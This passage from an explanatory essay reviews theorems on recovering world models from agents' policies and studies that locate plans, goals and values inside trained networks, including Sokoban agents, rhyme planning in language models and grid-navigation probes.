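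- At least some changes in the environment change the best decision.
- The analyst knows the utility function.
- The agent receives a description of each change and makes a good decision without further training. It can do this for every local change (one that alters a variable without consulting the others) and every random mixture of such changes.

They measure how good the decisions are by regret, the difference in average utility between the best policy and the agent's policy. For every change σ, the regret is at most δ:

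E[U under the agent's policy for σ] ≥ E[U under the best policy for σ] − δ.

If δ is zero, an analyst can use the policies alone to work out the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the utility. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as one where a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but never its average. If δ is small but not zero, the recovered probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. They describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model.

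The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose a mouse only has to guess where the cheese is, and the cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. An analyst who does not know q tells the mouse that someone will force the cheese to the left in a fraction r of episodes. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − r)q. The best guess switches from right to left when this probability is one half, at r = 4/9. From that switch, the analyst can calculate that q = 0.5 ÷ (5/9) = 0.9. If the mouse's regret can be as high as 0.05, the mouse may switch slightly too early or too late, and the analyst's estimate will fall between about 0.86 and 0.95.

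The theorem does not cover the mouse on the ice, because the mouse's choice affects its position. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since excluding them mainly simplifies the proof. The requirement that the agent adapt to every local change is a bigger limitation. A system can pass the test in *Discovering Agents* by responding to one change for the right reason, and the theorem does not imply that such a system has a complete causal model.

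### What pursuing many goals requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act repeatedly and can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules do not change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For every goal with up to n sub-goals in a row, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The failure rate δ is therefore relative to the best possible chance, whereas the regret in the earlier theorem is a difference.

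An analyst can then recover the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.75, as it is for moving in the chosen direction on the ice, and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.065 for goals with up to 101 sub-goals and at most 0.020 for goals with up to 1,001. Even an agent that often fails reveals an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

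To recover the model, the analyst offers the agent a choice between two bets. For the mouse, one might be "of the next 20 times I try to go right, I will land on the right at most r times", and the other "more than r times". The mouse's first action commits it to one of them. The probability of landing on the right at most 14 times is 0.38, and at most 15 times is 0.59, so the best choice switches when r reaches 15. Dividing 15 by 20 gives 0.75.

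Richens and colleagues also tested a version of this method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model's average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They prove the opposite for agents that optimize only for the immediate result of an action. An optimal agent's policy then places no useful limits on the probabilities, because the agent only has to identify which action is most likely to reach each goal, not how likely that action is to succeed.

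Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act randomly and see only part of the environment, provided that δ is below one half. The theorem holds even if the agent sees nothing. In the proof, the best agent makes an informed first choice between two bets and then moves at random, and it may achieve its goal without finding out that it has. This is possible because the goals refer to the true state of the environment. If they refer to the agent's observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the world behind those observations. A joint model must likewise specify whether the mouse's goal is to get the cheese or to receive a signal that it has done so.

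### A recoverable model may have no location

These theorems show that an analyst can calculate a model of the environment from a capable agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say this does not show how the agent uses the model, for instance whether it plans with it. But they conclude that the model must be encoded in the network's activations, because the policy is a function of those activations.

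This conclusion is too strong if it means that some part of the activations represents the model during a run. A network could handle the bets about the ice with a list of 21 first actions, one for each value of r from 0 to 20, and then keep trying to go right. An analyst who tried all 21 values would recover the probability 0.75. But in any single run the network looks up only one entry, so nothing in its activations needs to represent 0.75, and an interchange test for that probability would have nothing to swap. The information is in the list as a whole, which is stored in the weights.

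The number of goals of a given depth grows extremely fast with depth, so a list is impractical for an agent that can pursue all of them, and a compact internal model is more likely in practice. However, the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of n goals, which needs only a short list.

The model may also be outside the network. The informed mouse network adapts perfectly when its readings are accurate, but it needs only whether each probability is above one half. If someone announces that they will force the cheese to the left in 30% of episodes, whatever sets the cheese reading must use q = 0.9 to calculate that the cheese will still be on the right 63% of the time. An analyst would recover q from the whole system's behaviour, but q would be held in the source of the readings rather than in the network.

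Richens and colleagues warn that it may be circular to test a network by intervening on a supposed world model inside it and checking that behaviour changes consistently. They argue that assuming the agent still acts competently after such interventions is almost the same as assuming it has a causal model. The objection is fair if a researcher takes that competence for granted. It is weaker when the interventions test for competence, because that test can fail, as it did when researchers looked for the cheese reading in network 2's hidden layer.

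The theorems are a reason to expect that some very capable systems contain useful information about the environment, but they don't establish whether that information is in a form that causal abstraction can find. They are therefore not enough to defend the fourth premise.

### A goal variable or stored responses

Internal experiments can still distinguish between explanations of behaviour. Consider a network that guides a mouse along a row of five squares, numbered from left to right, with cheese on one and water on another. Several body signals indicate whether the mouse needs food or drink. A researcher has found some coordinates that affect its moves and has three hypotheses about what they carry:

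- the item the mouse is after, cheese or water;
- the square it is heading for;
- a stored response, which is the move that the network has learned for the whole situation.

The base input has the mouse on square 3, cheese on 1 and water on 5. The mouse is seeking cheese, so it normally goes left. The researcher copies the coordinates from three other runs into the base run. The last three columns give the move each hypothesis predicts after the swap.

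| Source run | Move in the source | If they carry the item | If they carry the square | If they carry the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse on 2, cheese on 4, water on 1, after water | left | right | left | left |
| Mouse on 1, cheese on 2, water on 5, after cheese | right | left | left | right |
| Mouse on 3, cheese on 5, water on 1, after cheese | right | left | right | right |

Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern. In the first run, the swap gives the mouse the goal of finding water. If the mouse then goes right, towards the water in its own surroundings, neither the source's move nor the source's destination would have produced that choice. Similar results across many layouts and different body signals would favour a goal variable over stored responses.

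Most pairs of runs are less informative. A version with only cheese, never on the mouse's own square, has 320 pairs after excluding swaps that would make the mouse's own square its destination. The "square" and "response" hypotheses predict the same move for 240 of these pairs, so coordinates that carry only the next move would score 0.75 as a variable for the destination. Researchers should report the score on the other 80 pairs, where the cheese in the source run is between the mouse's positions in the two runs.

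Some experiments can't distinguish the goal hypothesis from the response hypothesis. If the mouse always starts in the middle on firm ground and only ever looks for cheese, "heading for the right square" and "going right" are the same variable. Varying the ice separates them. In the informed mouse network, swapping the cheese reading and swapping the response lead to different predictions in the eight pairs where the base and the source have different ice readings. Swapping network 1's cheese unit gives the result predicted for the cheese reading in all eight, while swapping network 2's whole hidden layer gives the result predicted for the response. The response hypothesis always succeeds at a network's output, so its success there isn't evidence against a goal variable in an earlier layer.

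The comparison also depends on what "stored responses" means. A network could represent the item separately and then look up each move in a table of items and layouts. If the table has the right move for every combination, no interchange intervention can distinguish this network from one that works out the direction, unless the researcher also examines the intermediate steps. Combinations missing from the training data could reveal a difference, because the table might have no suitable entry for them.

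Even a variable that passes all these tests may not be a goal under the causal definition. The network might head for whatever item the variable specifies, whether or not going there helps it get food or water. To test this, the researcher can hand out food and water by lottery, give the network enough information to detect that its moves no longer affect what it receives, and repeat the swaps. If changing the item from cheese to water still changes the move, the variable steers the network, but the network is not adapting for the sake of the cheese or the water.

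## Experiments that look for goals and plans inside trained networks

Researchers have looked for plans, values and goals inside networks that play puzzle games, write rhymes, find routes and shop online. Some proposed a variable in advance, while others searched the network for one. Some only trained a probe to read the variable from the activations. Others also changed the variable and checked whether the network's behaviour changed as a model of the decision would predict. The studies also differ in their controls and in whether the researchers altered how the environment responds to actions.

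In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues found that they could influence where a maze-solving network went by editing its internal signal for the cheese in the maze. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. Later studies examined more of the computation between the input position and the chosen move.

### Plans on a game board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The network has no built-in model of the game's rules. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

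Bush and colleagues proposed two variables for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either variable can also be "never". Linear probes could predict both variables from the 32 numbers for the square, and did much better than probes given only the board.

To change the variable for a square, the researchers added the probe's vector for the chosen value to the network's activations for that square. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a longer one. They set the variable to "never" on the short route and to the appropriate direction of movement at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random vectors of about the same length.

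| Layer | Player's route, probe directions | Player's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked better than one might expect. In layer 3, five random sets had an average success rate of 27.8% on the player's route, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have worked more than half the time. There is also some doubt about what the probe directions change. Writing "never" on a square may have much the same effect as drawing a wall there, and a network that plans would take the long route in either case.

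Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network with the same design and found its plan without probes. They inspected all 96 of its channels, each of which holds one number for each square, and labelled 59 as path channels. A path channel's values are high at squares where the player or a box will later move in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased only partly explains the difference.

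Taufeeque and colleagues made the network choose a different move in 86.3% of cases by editing the channels for box movements, compared with 82.5% when they used a probe. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They think the probes did worse because probes also rely on channels that only correlate with the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues then traced how the weights build the plan. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels, and these numbers spread back along a blocked path and erase it. Because the plan and its obstacles share channels, it is less surprising that "never" might act like a wall. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards could solve a 40 × 40 level. They found similar mechanisms in four more trained networks.

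Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also compare the path channels to a value function, which estimates future reward. It would be an unusual value function, because the activations do not fall as a path gets longer, even though the network lost 0.1 points for each step in training. The network tends to choose short routes only because a short path connects to its target first.

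The evidence for a plan is very strong, since experimenters can read the plan, edit it and trace how the weights construct it. The evidence for a goal in the causal sense is weaker. The network sees only the board and its weights no longer change, so it would presumably keep pushing boxes onto the targets even if they stopped giving rewards. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the plan adapts when walls appear or disappear, but these changes affect only the layout of one level and leave the rules of the game the same.

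### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a rhyming couplet can test whether the model chooses the last word before it writes the words leading up to it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a separate model to break activations down into features, most of which stand for a single idea. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line.

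Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the last word and the words before it. The researchers also switched on features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) offers a definition of planning based on this kind of result. A model plans if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and a context that suits the word. The second condition matters because a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next in any case.

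Their simplest test is the choice between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it writes "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose features they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, consistently chose correctly. Hanna and Ameisen searched for features that represented the coming noun and changed them:

- Setting the features to zero made "an" less likely in cases where the model had been right.
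- Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had been wrong.
- Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which is the more common article.
- Multiplying random features did not help.

The effects became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features. The features for "accountant" therefore seem to promote "an" partly through intermediate features, such as those for saying "an". In couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

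*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how misleading a probe can be on this task. In the largest model they studied from each of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, but on ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, which amounts to an interchange intervention on the rhyme.

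In Gemma-3-27B, swapping activations at the line break moved the ending to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, depending on the layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same swap had almost no effect in any layer, although swapping activations at the last word of the first line worked well. These two models keep using the original rhyme word and make little use of the information at the line break. The 63% is a rough estimate from five pairs of poems with 20 samples each (95% interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

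*What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in a much wider range of models, 23 in all. Adding the average difference in activations between two kinds of text changed both the last words and the words leading up to them. Part of the disagreement may come from where the activations are changed. When Ma and Rui tried a similar method on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it worked at the rhyme word but not at the line break. As with misleading subspaces, changing the output does not show that the model normally plans in the same way.

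Even the clearest of these results cannot show whether a model adapts to the effects of its actions, because nothing in the experiments responds to the poem the model writes.

### A map that is easier to read than to change

Language models that navigate do have an environment that responds to their moves. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A non-linear probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. On 11 × 11 grids, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

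On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model often pursued the goal using an inaccurate map. The figure is hard to interpret on its own, though, because a wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by chance.

In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the map by copying in activations from a run where the player or the goal was on a different square. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the description is close to giving the model a different grid.

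Some of their behavioural tests resemble the causal test of agency. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key in every run. Without the door, it did so in 17% of runs. Removing the door means that the key no longer helps the model reach the goal, so the drop suggests that the key was mostly a means to an end. But useless keys still influenced the model's choice of route. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

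### Values that do not decide the action

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to a utility: the value of an action, which is the future reward expected after taking it. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of another language model, Qwen2.5, on two tasks. In one, the model has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid. It sees only the four neighbouring squares at a time but keeps a record of what it has seen. In the other, it has 15 steps to buy something from a simulated online shop and is scored from 0 to 1 on how well the product matches an instruction.

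All three models often performed badly. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on only 12.6% of the grids, and it alternated between the same two actions at some point in 81.2% of its attempts. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether the models failed to evaluate their options or failed to use those evaluations.

They defined the value of each action in advance. On the grid, a move is better if it leaves a shorter route to the goal on the map seen so far, assuming unseen squares are open. No such formula exists for the shop, so for each product they let the model continue 40 times after clicking it and averaged the final scores. They then trained linear probes to rank the actions.

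The probes often identified the better action when the model chose a worse one. This happened in 34.2% to 58.3% of decisions on the grid, depending on the model, and in 39.8% to 43.9% of decisions in the shop. The model made a good choice while the probe was wrong in at most 1.8% of grid decisions and 12.7% of shop decisions. Luo and colleagues call this gap value–policy dissociation.

The way the probes were trained partly explains the gap. On the grid, the probes learned from the correct values on 1,200 maps. Luo and colleagues had already found that the model's activations contain a very accurate map, so a probe could do some of the evaluation itself. The probes did beat a rule that always moves towards the goal, even when an obstacle forced a detour, but that comparison does not show how well a probe would do on a network with random weights.

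The interventions provide better evidence. Luo and colleagues first pushed the activations in the direction that the probe uses to read value, with little effect on the model's choices. They then developed a method called Natural Value Transport, which learns how activations differ when values differ. For the grid, they compared pairs of observations that were identical except that one square was blocked in one and free in the other. For the shop, they compared two products on the same page. They chose the matrix B that minimises

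Σ wᵢ ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖².

Here Δhᵢ is the difference in activations for pair i, Δvᵢ is the difference in value, and wᵢ is the pair's weight. The last term discourages large entries in B. The researchers add Bδv to the activations to make one action look better than another by δv.

These edits shifted the models' preferences towards the action that the probe ranked higher, most consistently in late layers. Random directions of the same size did not consistently reproduce this pattern, nor did directions learned after shuffling the values among the pairs, so the size of the edit alone cannot explain the effect.

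Finally, Luo and colleagues used the probe to pick an action and the edit to make the model favour it, throughout whole episodes.

| Model | Grid success, normal | Grid success, steered | Shop score, normal | Shop score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 30% | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% | 64% | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 68% | 0.358 | 0.452 |

The grid results come from 100 maps, so the improvement for GPT-OSS-20B is only six maps and could be due to chance. On the grid, the controller also replaced impossible moves with the best-scoring possible move, which may account for some of the gains.

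It is also uncertain whether the edits change value. On the grid, they come from comparisons between blocked and free squares, so an edit might make the model represent a square as blocked rather than a move as less valuable. One could check this by learning the edit from blocked squares and testing it after moving the goal, which changes the value of moves without adding obstacles.

Still, the study gives a strong reason not to infer a decision variable from a successful probe. Network 3, the mouse network with an unused copy of the ice reading, was an extreme case because the copy never affected the choice. In this study, the probed information seems to affect the choice unreliably, and an experimenter can strengthen its influence.

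*ManipScope* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced some of the internal representations in robot policies with those from a run with a different instruction. The robot's planned actions changed, but the experiment did not establish that the change helped the robot towards the other instruction's goal. The paper recommends checking the direction of an effect before treating it as evidence about goals.

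### Comparing the designs

| Study | Variable | Where it came from | Change inside the network | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | planned movements | proposed in advance | added probe directions | random directions, probes on the board |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | planned movements | found by inspection | erased and edited channels | other channels, probes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | coming word | found by search | suppressed and boosted features | random features |
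| Ma and Rui | coming rhyme | proposed in advance | swapped activations between poems | ordinary text, other positions |
| Arghal and colleagues | map of the grid | proposed in advance | swapped activations between grids | linear and non-linear probes |
| Luo and colleagues | value of each action | proposed in advance | added learned directions | random, shuffled and probe directions |

Most of these comparisons test whether any other edit would have worked as well. Fewer test whether a different variable would explain the same result, such as an obstacle instead of a plan or a blocked square instead of a low value. The Sokoban work by Bush and colleagues comes closest to including an untrained control. They examined their network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and the planned movements became readable at about the same time as the network began to benefit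 from extra computation time.

Arghal and colleagues did not change the rules of the environment when they edited activations. The locked-door experiment changed what an action could achieve, but they did not combine it with their activation swaps. Standard alignment tests also keep the environment fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, a 2025 paper that uses distributed alignment search, creates its training examples by changing a variable in the high-level model while freezing the environment's state.

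Other work changes actions but not activations. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a method that adds small random shifts to a policy's actions, records the effect on total reward, and fits a simple causal model to the results. The theorems showing that a causal model can be recovered from an agent's behaviour do not use activations either. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists interventions on activations among the harder problems that remain.

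### The missing experiment

A limited search found no study that runs both an internal alignment test and a causal agency test on the same network, although one may exist. Such a study could use the mouse example. The researcher would start with the frozen network that remembers one random round on the ice, and give it an ice reading in the second round so that "the cheese is usually on the right" and "go right" are different variables. For the alignment test, the researcher would use interchange interventions to locate the network's guess about the cheese, then compare the score with those for an untrained copy of the network and for the hypothesis of a stored response. In the agency test, with the ice at p = 0.75, moving the cheese from mostly right to mostly left should again lower the chance of going right from 0.70 to 0.30, and a lottery should make it 0.50. To combine the tests, the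 researcher would leave the cheese mostly on the left and copy in the internal guess from runs where the cheese was mostly on the right. If the chance of going right returns to 0.70, the internal variable carries the network's adaptation to the cheese. If it stays at 0.30, the network adapts in some other way, however well the variable scored in the alignment test.
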